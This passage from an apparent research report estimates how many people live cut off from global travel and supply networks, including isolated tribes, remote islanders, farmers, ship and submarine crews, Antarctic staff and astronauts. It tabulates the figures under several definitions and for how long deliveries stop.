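The last figure comes from Down To Earth's *The Sentinelese and other tribes of the Andamans are minuscule in number*. From 1991 on, the figures include only the islanders in view when a party came near, so each is a minimum, and the low numbers don't show that the people are close to dying out. Live Science cites Survival International's estimate of 50 to 150, and other published estimates go as high as 400.

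The two counts of 2001 could have produced a proper estimate. If one party sees n₁ people, a second independently sees n₂, and m people appear in both counts, the population is roughly

N ≈ n₁·n₂ / m

With counts of 31 and 39, the population would be about 60 if 20 people appeared in both counts, and about 120 if 10 did. The official account does not give the overlap. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to come to the beach. If the old and the sick stay in the forest, the population is larger than the formula's estimate.

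Counts of this kind missed most of the Jarawa, another people of the Andaman Islands. Census officials counted 31 Jarawa in 1981, when they estimated the true number at about 200, and 89 in 1991. The Jarawa began to seek contact in 1998, so in 2001 officials could interview them and photograph each person to avoid counting anyone twice. They found 241. The earlier parties had therefore probably seen about 15 percent of the population in 1981 and 37 percent in 1991, ignoring any growth in the 1990s. If the party that saw 39 people on North Sentinel saw a similar share, the island had between about 105 and 250 inhabitants. It probably saw a larger share, because North Sentinel is small and the Jarawa range over a long stretch of forest.

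India is considering a "non-invasive thermal census" of the island for its 2027 census, according to The Week's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025). Heat cameras could count people without anyone landing, but trees would hide some of them and a pig might be mistaken for a child. The islanders don't farm, so their population can't be estimated from the area of their gardens.

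### Why anthropologists avoid the word "uncontacted"

Huertas told Live Science that "uncontacted" is misleading because it suggests people who live in a bubble and never left the Stone Age. Some of the Mashco Piro descend from people who escaped slavery on rubber estates in the nineteenth century and have avoided outsiders ever since, so their isolation is a result of contact. Anthropologists in Peru coined the phrase "peoples in voluntary isolation", and some in Brazil prefer "refugees in their own land". Survival International uses "uncontacted" in English, but its definition allows for occasional meetings.

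The word "isolated" also covers groups that differ in how long ago they last had contact with others. Most isolated peoples have metal tools, which they got by trading with other groups, raiding, or picking up what others had lost. The Hi-Merimã in Brazil seem to meet other isolated peoples regularly. A register of isolated peoples therefore lists groups that refuse a lasting relationship with outsiders, but gives little information about which have gone 60 days without meeting any.

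Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) reports that about 20 isolated Awá walked up to a Guajajara village in north-eastern Brazil on 16 November 2026. They asked for food, probably because loggers and ranchers have destroyed so much of their forest, according to Rao's *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food* (2026). They failed the travel test that day, and their independence of supply was already in doubt because Olimpio Guajajara, one of the guards who patrol the shared territory, had told Survival International that his people planted yams for the Awá. An isolated group whose forest is disappearing may depend on its neighbours for part of its diet.

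### Remote islands

Island censuses are far better than any estimate made from a helicopter, but published figures still disagree. Heath (2024), in *The world's most isolated settlements*, gives 264 people for Tristan da Cunha, while a figure published during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak was 216. The larger figure may include islanders who were abroad, or the population may have shrunk. Heath gives 50 for Pitcairn, as do Turchin and Green. For Ittoqqortoormiit, a town on the east coast of Greenland, Heath's article gives 450 in the text and 551 in a photo caption. Together, the three places have between about 700 and 900 people.

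Ships can reach Ittoqqortoormiit only in summer because of the ice, so it depends on a helicopter for most of the year. Pitcairn, like Tristan, can be reached only by boat. People in all three places fish, farm or hunt, but they import fuel, medicine and some of their food. Heath repeats a report that Tristan went ten years without mail around the First World War, after the annual supply ship stopped coming. Passing ships may still have visited, so the island probably had some contact during that decade. Even so, the report is good evidence that the islanders could live on potatoes, fish and livestock, at least before they had machines that need diesel.

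Lists of the world's most remote places leave out most of the people who live beyond global transport and supply networks. The outer atolls of Kiribati, Micronesia and French Polynesia have tens of thousands of residents, some of whom wait weeks or months between ships. A proper count would require checking the shipping and flight schedules for each atoll and applying the formula for N(L).

Larger islands change the number far more if the test is food supply alone, without regard to travel. The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson applied a food test in a study of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. They took the food energy each country produces per person, reduced it by the percentage that crop models predict, and identified the island nations that still had at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. In the worst case, with 150 million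 tonnes of soot, five of the 38 island nations in the data met that threshold.

| Country | Food produced now (kcal per person per day) | After the worst-case war |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |

These numbers come from the authors' summary of their preprint. The version later published in *Risk Analysis* revises some of the numbers but keeps the conclusions. Judging by the surpluses in the summary, the five countries have about 32 million people in total, about 26 million of them Australians.

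Those 32 million people would still depend on supply networks even with enough calories. Boyd and Wilson's result assumes that farms still get fuel and that food is shared fairly. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only refinery, moves food almost entirely by road, and lacks the industry to make many spare parts. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade it might sink to the level of an eighteenth-century farming society. Such a society is still a large population that feeds itself, so the important question for extinction is how many people would die during the decline, which Boyd and Wilson do not estimate. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands may decline less, since more of their people already farm by hand.

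Their rankings also favor well-connected places. The thirteen indicators of resilience include internet use, manufacturing exports and access to trading partners. Their earlier paper, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 national indices into a score from 0 to 1 and put Australia first with 0.71, ahead of New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. All three receive frequent flights, so none passes the travel test.

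### Farmers and travel-time maps

For people on land, the usual way to measure remoteness is a map of travel times. Daniel Weiss and colleagues published the best-known one in 2018. They divided the land surface into cells about a kilometre wide and gave each a travel speed, based on the roads, railways, rivers, slopes and vegetation in it. An algorithm then found the quickest route from every cell to the nearest densely populated centre, roughly a town of 50,000 or more. Laying the result over a population grid gives the number of people beyond any chosen time:

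R(t) = Σ pⱼ, summed over all cells j whose travel time exceeds t

where pⱼ is the population of cell j. Weiss and colleagues found that about 81 percent of people lived within an hour of such a centre, which left roughly 1.4 billion further away. A 2020 successor measured travel to clinics and hospitals and found about 650 million people more than an hour away even with a vehicle.

Such a sum is least reliable for the remote areas that matter here. A population grid spreads census totals over an area using clues such as buildings and roads, so it is least accurate where the census is old and trees hide the houses. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had not held a census since 1984 when the 2018 map came out. The map also covers only surface travel, so a highland village with an airstrip looks more remote than it is.

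The map measures how long a journey would take, but the travel test depends on how often somebody makes one, so a better grid would not turn the map into a count of people who are cut off. A village of 500 people, two days' walk from the nearest town, might have 250 adults. If each adult makes the trip only once a year, alone and at a random time, the village sends out about two travellers every three days, and the chance that it goes 30 days without sending anyone is about one in a billion. If people walk in parties of five, the chance rises to about 2 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if the whole village makes just eight trips a year, even without counting visits from traders, teachers and relatives.

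Journeys are spread unevenly through the year. People travel for harvests and festivals and stay at home in the rains, and snow closes some mountain valleys for months. Some farming communities therefore pass a 30-day test for part of the year. The number is unknown because counting them would require records of journeys, and the maps show terrain.

The number of people who could feed themselves is larger and just as uncertain. Rodriguez wrote in 2020 that there are "probably between 1 and 2 billion" subsistence farmers. She considered a pandemic that kills half of humanity and then brings down industrial food, water and power, and assumed that at least a tenth of the surviving farmers would still have the land, skills and inputs to keep farming. At the low end of her range, half a billion farmers would survive, and a tenth of them is 50 million people, her minimum. The same tenth of all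 subsistence farmers alive today is 100 to 200 million people.

Rodriguez spent five to ten hours on that part of the analysis, working from popular books, newspaper articles and interviews, and presented it as a first step. The figure of one tenth is a judgement. The base is also uncertain, since subsistence can mean eating most of what one grows or merely owning a small farm, and many smallholders sell crops and buy food. The wider definition includes people who would go hungry within months of losing fertiliser or a market. Rodriguez also noted that farmers who had to flee would lose much of their advantage, because survival skills are specific to a place. Her example was the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped men died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

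Even so, the estimates are so far apart that errors in them hardly affect the comparison. If Rodriguez's estimate of one tenth were ten times too high, there would still be 10 million self-sufficient farmers, several hundred times the highest estimate for the isolated peoples.

### Where COVID-19 arrived

COVID-19 tested how well remoteness protects people. In April 2020 The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, listed ten remote places that the virus had not reached. Langton followed up on them in *One year later*.

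| Place | People | COVID-19 by April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tristan da Cunha | 216 to 264 | None |
| Kerguelen | 45 in winter, up to 100 in summer | None |
| Palmerston, Cook Islands | Small atoll; the Cook Islands have 17,000 people | None |
| Ittoqqortoormiit, Greenland | 400 to 551 | None |
| Longyearbyen, Svalbard | 2,700 | None |
| Oymyakon, Siberia | Under 1,000 | Unclear |
| Villa Las Estrellas, Antarctica | About 100 | First case in December 2020 |
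| Utqiagvik, Alaska | 4,500 | Several hundred cases and at least four deaths in the surrounding region |
| La Rinconada, Peru | About 30,000 | Infections, though reportedly few deaths |
| Siwa Oasis, Egypt | 33,000 | No local figures; tourism fell by almost 90 percent |

Miners and tourists regularly travel to places that look remote on a map, such as La Rinconada, a gold-mining town more than 5,100 metres up in the Andes, and Siwa, over 600 kilometres from Cairo. Villa Las Estrellas, on an Antarctic island, had a COVID-19 case soon after 36 people tested positive at the Chilean base it is linked to.

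Most of the places that stayed free of the virus had shut themselves off in time. Tristan banned all visitors at the start of the pandemic. Greenland stopped non-essential flights and had recorded only 31 cases and no deaths. Langton also listed Tonga, Pitcairn, American Samoa and Saint Helena among the places without a single case. Tonga's first case came in October 2021, in a quarantined traveller. The virus did not begin to spread there until February 2022, almost two years into the pandemic, after two port workers tested positive while Tonga was accepting aid for the victims of a volcanic eruption.

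COVID-19 killed Aruká Juma, the last man of the Juma people of the Amazon, in 2021. He had survived a 1964 massacre in which gunmen killed at least 60 Juma. Missionaries reached his group three years later, and it had fairly regular contact with FUNAI from 1988, so his death does not show that the virus reached anyone in isolation. Testing could not have detected such a case, because health workers do not visit isolated groups. If an epidemic killed most of one, the first sign might be an abandoned garden, and a monitoring team could easily conclude that the group had moved on.

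## Counting people who are away for a time: crews at sea, submariners and polar staff

Island and forest populations are made up of mostly the same people from one month to the next, but crews change. In September 2026 Who Is In Space, a website that tracks everyone in orbit, listed ten people by name. In early December there were ten again, but at least four of the first ten had gone home. A snapshot count therefore measures how many places are filled on a ship or station, though different people fill them in turn.

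### The arithmetic of a snapshot

The number of people away on a given day equals the number who leave each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay away:

N = λ · D

where λ is departures per day and D is the average trip in days. Suppose a navy sends out a submarine every five days and each stays out for 70. Then λ is 0.2, and 14 boats are at sea. With 155 people on each, that is 2,170 people. Over a year the navy fills more than 11,000 places on patrols, so an annual figure would overstate the snapshot about fivefold.

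Only some of those 2,170 have been away long enough to matter. If departures are evenly spread, the boats at sea on a random day have been out for anything from 0 to 70 days, and each length of time is equally likely. The share whose last contact was more than T days ago is therefore

(D − T) / D

as long as D is greater than T, and zero otherwise. With T at 14 days, a 70-day patrol gives 56/70, or 80 percent, and a 20-day passage gives 6/20, or 30 percent.

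When trips vary in length, putting the average into the formula gives the wrong answer. If half of all voyages last 4 days and half last 20, the average is 12 days, which suggests that nobody is ever more than 14 days out. But the long voyages account for 20 of every 24 days at sea, and 6 of those 20 days come after day 14, so the true share of time at sea spent beyond 14 days is 6/24, or 25 percent.

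Both formulas also assume that nothing reaches the crew between departure and return. If supply vessels call along the way, D should be the number of days between calls.

### Merchant ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, puts the seafaring workforce at 1.8 million, though the shipping news outlet Riviera said this may be conservative. The newest industry estimate, from the *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026) by BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, is 2,565,580. Both figures include the many seafarers who are at home on leave at any given time.

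The best figure for the number of seafarers aboard comes from IMO's pandemic-era *Frequently asked questions about how COVID-19 is impacting seafarers*, which reports that nearly one million were working on some 60,000 large cargo ships on any given day. Since 2021 the merchant fleet has grown by 14 percent, to 85,148 ships, and the industry's demand for seafarers by 35 percent. Scaling the million by these rates gives 1.1 to 1.4 million people aboard now. The lower end is more likely, because some of the extra demand probably comes from cruise lines, which had mostly stopped sailing early in the pandemic. Cruise ships now need about 480,000 seafarers, based on percentages from BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, but these ships usually call at a port every few days.

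The share of cargo crews far from their last port depends on how long passages take. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, reports that ships carried 12,720 million tons of cargo in 2024, for a total of 66,781 billion ton-miles. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average haul of about 5,250 miles. A cargo ship at a typical speed of 13 knots covers that in nearly 17 days, so the formula puts about 17 percent of crews more than 14 days from their last port.

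That percentage is sensitive to voyage length because D is so close to T. The transport news site Trans.info reported that the average haul in 2018 was 4,831 miles. At the same speed, the share past 14 days would have been under 10 percent, so a voyage 9 percent longer raises the share by about three quarters. UNCTAD attributes much of the recent lengthening to ships avoiding the Red Sea and going round the Cape of Good Hope.

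The average is also weighted by cargo, so it is a poor guide to how long crews spend at sea. A giant ore carrier sailing from Brazil to China has about as many crew as a much smaller ship that crosses the North Sea every other day, but it accounts for far more ton-miles. The average passage per crew must be well under 17 days. Nobody seems to publish it, so the table below gives results for three possible values. They are based on the assumptions that ships spend two thirds of their time under way and that passage lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short trips and a few long ones. The share of crews at sea who are past T is then e^(−T/D).

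| Average passage | Past 14 days, per million aboard | Past 30 days, per million aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 41,000 | 1,700 |
| 7 days | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| 10 days | 164,000 | 33,000 |

Of the 1.1 to 1.4 million people aboard merchant ships, about 45,000 to 230,000 have been out of port for more than two weeks. The 30-day figures are probably too high, because few passages last much more than 40 days and the exponential curve has no upper limit.

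Seafarers are isolated for much less time than their contracts last, because they meet pilots, inspectors and dockers at every port, and any of these people could bring a disease aboard. IMO gives four to six months as the typical contract length, with a legal maximum of 11 months. Even sailors who never go ashore have this contact. In a survey by the seafarers' trade union federation that SAFETY4SEA (2025) reported, more than a quarter of 5,879 respondents had no shore leave during their contract.

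Cargo ships carry enough food for several weeks, or a few months with rationing. They can take on more at any port that will serve them, and during the pandemic some crews stayed aboard for 18 months. The shipping magazine Hansa reported from a 2024 survey that women make up 1% of the people working aboard ships, which is about one woman for every five ships with crews of 20.

### Fishing fleets

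Distant-water fishing vessels, which work far from their home countries, carry fewer people in total but stay out much longer. We found no worldwide count of these crews. China's government puts its distant-water fleet at about 2,500 vessels, and Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Spain also have large fleets. If there are 5,000 vessels worldwide with 25 people on each, 125,000 people are aboard, but the real number could plausibly be half that or nearly twice as high.

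Some of these vessels stay away from port for a year or more by meeting refrigerated carrier ships, which collect the catch and deliver fuel, food and sometimes new crew. D should therefore be the interval between carrier visits. If a carrier comes every 60 days, then at any given time 77 percent of crews have gone more than 14 days without a visit and half have gone more than 30. The carrier may have been at sea for two or three weeks when it arrives, long enough for an infection aboard to become apparent.

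On these guesses, fishing vessels carry roughly 50,000 to 150,000 people past the 14-day mark, about as many as the whole merchant fleet, and probably more than the fleet at 30 days. Unlike cargo ships, they can also catch food for as long as their fuel and gear last. Their crews are almost entirely male.

### Submarines

Missile submarines avoid all contact on patrol, while attack submarines, which made up most of the 59 American submarines Beckstead counted, often visit ports. Turchin and Green counted about 38 large missile submarines in the world in 2017. If the 10 boats at sea in their table are all of this kind, about a quarter are on patrol, with some 1,000 people aboard. If half are on patrol, and all have crews as large as the 155 on an American Ohio-class boat, there are 19 boats at sea with nearly 3,000 people.

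If patrols last 70 days and departures are evenly spaced, 80 percent of these 1,000 to 3,000 people have been out for more than 14 days, 57 percent for more than 30, and 14 percent for more than 60. Navies do not publish patrol schedules, so the real spacing may be less even. Britain and France each aim to have at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, so at least two crews should be out on any date.

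A submarine that runs low on food could resupply from a ship, but this would reveal its position and end its isolation. In 2016 the US Navy chose 50 women to serve on its Ohio-class submarines. Because each submarine has two alternating crews, Turchin and Green expected only a few women in each crew, with most of them ashore at any time. The number of women has probably grown since then.

### Antarctica

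Antarctica has no permanent population. The usual estimates, which add up national programmes' figures for their own stations, are about 5,000 staff in summer and 1,000 in winter. These figures are based largely on how many people each station can house, so the number present may be lower. The largest station, McMurdo, run by the United States, can host up to 1,200 people, according to *How the COVID-19 pandemic signaled the demise of Antarctic exceptionalism* (Liggett, Frame and colleagues, 2024). Tourists on cruise ships add thousands more in summer, but a typical trip takes less than two weeks, so (D − T)/D is zero for them when T is 14 days.

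The formula does not work for station staff because their departures are not evenly spread. Nearly everyone who winters at an inland station is cut off from February or March until October or November, as at the South Pole. If a station is closed for 240 days a year, there is a 62 percent chance that a catastrophe on a random date would happen more than 14 days into its isolation, and a 49 percent chance that it would happen more than 60 days in.

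The expected number past 14 days is about 600, though the actual number varies between almost none and nearly 1,000. The winter figure is a little too high, because some stations near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula receive flights in winter. Stations have food and fuel for the winter and usually a reserve in case the next ship cannot get through. Resupply or medical evacuation in winter is rarely possible. Most of the larger programmes send both men and women, usually with more men, but no sex ratio for the whole continent was found.

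### Orbit

People in orbit are easy to count. On 2 December 2026, seven were on the International Space Station, according to NASA's *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station* (2026). China's Tiangong station had six people aboard after a new crew docked on 25 November (Wall, 2026, *Pakistani astronaut becomes 1st international visitor to China's Tiangong space station (photos)*). A Shenzhou capsule, which seats three, landed on 30 November (Jiang, Saifi and McCarthy, 2026, *The International Space Station is winding down*), so three people should have stayed on Tiangong. That makes ten people in orbit, down from thirteen for five days in late November.

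Four astronauts who came home from the International Space Station in October had spent 237 days in space, according to CBS News' *SpaceX launches crew to space station* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Tiangong* (2026) reports nine crew rotations between November 2022 and November 2026, one every six months. For six-month stays, the formula would suggest that 92 percent of Tiangong's crew members have been aboard for more than 14 days.

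The true figure on 2 December was probably zero for both stations. Tiangong had received its new crew a week earlier, and two cargo craft had brought nearly nine tons of supplies to the International Space Station around the end of November. A sealed cargo craft is less likely than a person to bring a disease, so the crew may be safer than a strict count suggests.

Without deliveries, either station could support its crew for some months. The crew would then have to return to Earth in the docked capsules and face whatever had happened there. Two of the seven people on the International Space Station are women. Jessica Watkins flew up in the autumn (NASA, 2026), and Anna Kikina arrived in July (NASA, *New Crew Members Welcomed to International Space Station*, 2026).

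### Supplies and resupply compared

| Group | People away on a typical day | Past 14 days | How long supplies last | Resupply while away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant crews | 1.1 to 1.4 million aboard, some of them in port | 45,000 to 230,000 | Weeks, or a few months with rationing | At any port that will serve the ship |
| Distant-water fishing crews | Perhaps 60,000 to 200,000 | About three quarters | Weeks to months, plus the catch | From carrier ships at sea |
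| Missile submarine crews | 1,000 to 3,000 | About 80 percent | Three to four months | Possible, but it ends the isolation |
| Antarctic staff, winter | About 1,000 | Nearly all | The winter and usually a reserve | Rarely possible |
| Antarctic staff, summer | About 5,000 | Few | Months | Frequent ships and aircraft |
| People in orbit | 10 | Probably none in early December 2026 | Some months | By cargo craft |

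The two rows for shipping contain most of the people and most of the uncertainty, so a better figure for either would change the estimate far more than an exact count of submariners. A better figure is possible for merchant ships because large ships broadcast their positions. Anyone with a year of tracking data could measure the time since each ship's last port call and multiply it by the size of its crew.

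### How the virus got in

In 1911 the explorer Douglas Mawson called Antarctica "the only almost germ-free continent left", and journalists described it in similar terms for most of 2020. But according to Liggett and colleagues, the COVID-19 virus had almost certainly reached Antarctic waters in March 2020 aboard the cruise ship Greg Mortimer. Of the 217 passengers and crew, 59 percent tested positive and one crew member died. Argentina would not let the ship return to Ushuaia as planned, and Uruguay eventually allowed it to anchor offshore.

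The first recorded COVID-19 cases at an Antarctic station came in December 2020, among maintenance workers at Chile's Bernardo O'Higgins base. The count rose from 36 infections to 58. Later outbreaks reached stations around the continent.

| Station | Date | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardo O'Higgins (Chile) | December 2020 | 58 people |
| Princess Elisabeth (Belgium) | December 2021 | 64 percent of a group of 25, all fully vaccinated |
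| Esperanza (Argentina) | January 2022 | 24 people, nine of whom left by helicopter |
| McMurdo (United States) | By November 2022 | About 10 percent of staff |
| Dumont d'Urville (France) | November 2022 | 20 of 21 staff |

All of these outbreaks happened between November and January, when ships and aircraft are running, so they are evidence that new arrivals break a station's isolation. They don't show that a closed winter station is unsafe. National programmes had cut their 2020–21 season to little more than what their year-round stations needed, but even a few arrivals were enough to cause an outbreak at O'Higgins, the only one at a station that season.

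Once the virus was inside a station, it usually infected most people in a small group. Liggett and colleagues cite compact, communal living, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate a patient, and dry air, which aggravates respiratory infections. No station reported a death, but staff are younger than the general population and pass medical checks before they travel. The continent has no intensive care. If a disease killed most of those it infected, a crew would probably survive or die together, so it makes little sense to count a fraction of each crew as safe.

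A crew can still be infected after weeks at sea. The Argentine trawler Echizen Maru returned to Ushuaia in July 2020 after 35 days, with several of its crew ill. Health officials in Tierra del Fuego reported that 57 of the 61 people aboard had tested positive for COVID-19, even though the crew had spent 14 days quarantined in a hotel and had tested negative before sailing.

Nobody established how the virus got aboard. A single infected person may have passed the tests, and the virus may then have spread from sailor to sailor, causing few symptoms at first. If each infection takes about five days to produce another, a chain of seven would last 35 days. Somebody may instead have brought the virus aboard with supplies after the quarantine. An older case is harder to explain. T. R. Allen and colleagues reported in 1973 that six of twelve men at an Antarctic base caught colds after 17 weeks of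 complete isolation, and laboratory tests did not find the cause.

Time at sea reliably protects a crew only if the ship left port before the disease began to spread. The Echizen Maru sailed months after SARS-CoV-2 began to circulate, so its crew could have been exposed before departure, however long they then stayed at sea.

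## Adding the groups together under different definitions

On an ordinary day, between about 1,500 and a billion people live beyond global transport and supply networks, depending mainly on what the phrase means. Four definitions cover the main possibilities:

- cut off from travel for at least 30 days, whatever supplies the group has;
- independent of supply for at least a year, however many visitors it gets;
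- both at once;
- both at once, in a community able to last a generation.

Thirty days is about how long the hantavirus outbreak on the Hondius went on before the alarm was raised. A one-year requirement excludes anyone living on stored supplies, because a year includes at least one full cycle of planting and harvest.

### The inputs

The earlier range for isolated peoples, 5,000 to 21,000, relied on a guess about average group size. Satellite images give a better estimate. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, used them to measure the forest that eight isolated groups in the Amazon had cleared for houses and gardens. They estimated that the largest group had about 400 people. At their rough density of nine people per hectare, the other seven would have between 27 and 120 people each, with a median of 44.

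If each entry of unknown size on Survival International's list has 44 people, adding the four largest known populations gives a total of about 10,500. *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia* (Kesler and Walker, 2015) located 28 villages with over 1,700 people, or about 61 per village. Using 61 instead of 44 would raise the total to about 14,000. The number of groups is also disputed. *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) gives only 30 to 50 isolated societies for the Amazon, where Survival International lists 187. With that lower count, the world total is about 4,000. The table therefore uses 4,000, 10,000 and 21,000.

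Not all of these people have gone 30 days without contact. In the Brazilian state of Acre, one isolated village is 13 km from the nearest contacted one. Neighbours there leave machetes and axes and plant gardens for the isolated people, hoping to prevent raids. On a strict reading, each new tool restarts the 30 days. The assumed share of isolated people who pass the 30-day test is half for the low value, four in five for the middle value and all for the high value.

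Nobody has compiled shipping schedules for remote islands and Arctic towns, so that row is an assumption. If 30,000 people live in places that see a ship or aircraft every 45 days, a third of them, or 10,000, have gone more than 30 days without one at any given time. The low value uses 10,000 people and about 36 days between visits, and the high value uses 60,000 people and 60 days. Between half and all of them, depending on the column, could feed themselves for a year.

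The middle value for subsistence farmers is Rodriguez's figure of 100 million people, and the low value is 10 million. Rodriguez meant the figure as a minimum, so the high value is half of two billion. Hardly any of these farmers go a month without outside contact, but snow closes some valleys for part of the year. The middle value here assumes that 100,000 people live in valleys that close for four months. On a quarter of all dates, those valleys have already been closed for more than 30 days, so the average over the year is 25,000 people. The high value assumes a million such people, and the low value assumes none. No survey supports any of these three assumptions.

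The rows for crews apply the formulas for time away to the numbers already given for each fleet. For fishing crews, the gap between visits from carrier ships is 40 days in the low column, 60 in the middle and 90 in the high.

The last definition requires a minimum group size. Walker and colleagues thought in 2016 that a newly contacted people has reasonable long-term prospects if it does not fall below 30 to 50 members. Writers on extinction usually ask for at least 100. Seven of the eight groups have at least 30 members, and together they include 97 percent of the people. Two groups have at least 100 members and include 64 percent. The one clearly growing group has about half of the people in all eight. The table uses that group's share for the low value, the share in groups of at least 100 for the middle value and the share in groups of at least 30 for the high value.

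Each cell gives low, middle and high values.

| Group | Cut off for 30 days | Independent for a year | Both | Both, and able to last a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated peoples | 2,000 / 8,000 / 21,000 | 4,000 / 10,000 / 21,000 | 2,000 / 8,000 / 21,000 | 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 |
| Remote islands and Arctic towns | 2,000 / 10,000 / 30,000 | 5,000 / 20,000 / 60,000 | 1,000 / 7,000 / 30,000 | 500 / 6,000 / 30,000 |
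| Subsistence farmers | 0 / 25,000 / 250,000 | 10 million / 100 million / 1 billion | 0 / 25,000 / 250,000 | 0 / 25,000 / 250,000 |
| Merchant crews | 2,000 / 11,000 / 46,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant-water fishing crews | 15,000 / 60,000 / 130,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missile submarine crews | 600 / 1,100 / 1,700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antarctic staff | 0 / 600 / 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22,000 / 116,000 / 480,000** | **10 million / 100 million / 1 billion** | **3,000 / 40,000 / 300,000** | **1,500 / 36,000 / 300,000** |

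The smallest and largest totals differ by nearly six orders of magnitude. The middle totals alone run from 36,000 to 100 million, a difference of about three and a half orders of magnitude. Each range is probably too wide, because its ends come from setting every input low or every input high.

Fishing crews make up about half of the middle estimate for people cut off for 30 days. Submariners, whom many writers think of first, make up one percent. Under the supply test, farmers make up nearly all of the total, and adding all 32 million inhabitants of the five island nations that could feed themselves through a nuclear winter would raise the middle estimate by less than a third.

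Requiring people to pass both tests removes every crew and nearly every farmer. Most of the people left in the middle column are in snowbound valleys, the row with the least evidence. Without that row, the middle total is 15,000 for both tests and 11,000 for communities that could last a generation. The size requirement makes little difference in the middle column because the supply test has already removed the ships and stations, where people stay only temporarily.

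### What happens when deliveries stop

The next table shows how many of the 116,000 people in the middle column who have been cut off for 30 days could still live where they are if all deliveries stopped today and never resumed.

| Group | Today | After 30 days | After 90 days | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant crews | 11,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant-water fishing crews | 60,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
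| Missile submarine crews | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antarctic staff | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote islands and Arctic towns | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Isolated peoples | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Farmers in closed valleys | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| **Total** | **116,000** | **110,000** | **73,000** | **40,000** | **38,000** |

Merchant crews drop out of the count first, because they have already been at sea for over a month and carry food for a few months at most. Submarine crews follow, since a boat that left port 30 to 70 days ago with four months of food will run out in another 50 to 90 days. Fishing crews can eat their catch, but they need fuel for their engines and fresh-water supply. Halving the number of fishing crews by day 90 is a guess.

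Antarctic stations last longer, since they stock up for the winter and usually keep a reserve. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the magazine Outside described the continent's 41 research bases as extremely vulnerable to a break in shipments, even though they were then free of the virus. Arctic towns and some atolls drop out of the count as imported fuel, flour and rice run short. Others last a few years, until their outboard motors and fishing gear wear out.

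People who drop out of the table do not necessarily die. A crew that runs out of food has to land, and might then live on what it finds ashore. Rodriguez expects that food and goods left in shops and warehouses could sustain some survivors for a year to a decade. But landing ends the crew's isolation and exposes it to whatever happened there.

The total hardly changes after the first year because the remaining people all produce their own food. Over the next nine years without deliveries, they run short of tools and medicine more than food. The table leaves out births, failed harvests and epidemics, so it shows only the effect of losing supplies.

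The count also falls if the disease spreads for longer before anyone notices. *Securing civilization against catastrophic pandemics* describes a "stealth" pandemic, which spreads widely with few symptoms and does its severe harm years later. With a 90-day threshold, the merchant ships, fishing vessels, submarines and remote islands in the middle column all drop to zero. That leaves about 400 Antarctic staff, 8,000 people in closed valleys and perhaps 5,000 isolated people, roughly 13,000 in all. If the disease spread silently for two years, the only people sure to have escaped would be the North Sentinel islanders and those forest groups that had avoided even their neighbours. Some of the groups on Survival International's list have not been that isolated, but nobody knows how many.

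### Where the estimate could be wrong

Double counting has little effect on the totals. Some farmers on remote islands appear in two rows, but under the supply test the island row is tiny compared with the farming row. Fishing crews don't overlap with merchant crews, because the workforce figures from the shipping associations BIMCO and ICS cover people qualified to serve on merchant ships. Isolated groups that move are harder to count only once. The isolated Yanomami in northern Brazil, for example, have lived in four places in 23 years. The gap between 187 isolated groups and 30 to 50 societies probably also reflects differences in how much evidence researchers require.

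The season matters far more. If all the closed valleys shut from December to the end of March, the 100,000 people in them would all have been cut off for more than 30 days by late March, and none would be cut off in August. The middle total for people cut off for 30 days would therefore fall from about 190,000 in late March to 90,000 in August, and the total for people who pass both tests would fall from 115,000 to 15,000, a factor of nearly eight. Antarctica has the opposite pattern, because most of its cut-off staff are there in the southern winter. Isolated peoples in Acre have more encounters with outsiders in the dry season, when they travel further.

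Group sizes are uncertain even for the Acre population, which is the best documented. Its clearings have grown by 17 percent a year since 2015, while Amazonian peoples typically grow by 3 to 4 percent a year after contact. Steel tools may explain much of the difference, because they let each person clear more forest. If the population had grown by 4 percent a year from 400 in 2014, it would have reached about 570 in 2023, near the bottom of the published range of 500 to 1,000. Assuming a constant number of people per hectare of clearing would have given a much higher estimate.

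Researchers can also lose track of a group. The isolated Yanomami abandoned their village in late 2014, and in early 2016 Walker, Kesler and Hill feared that they might be extinct. *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages* reports that satellite fire alerts then led researchers to a new site, where an image from May 2016 showed the people clearing large gardens around a bigger communal house. By 2023, a small farming village on the Peruvian side of the border with Acre had left no sign in satellite data for five years. Its people may have died out, or they may be better hidden.

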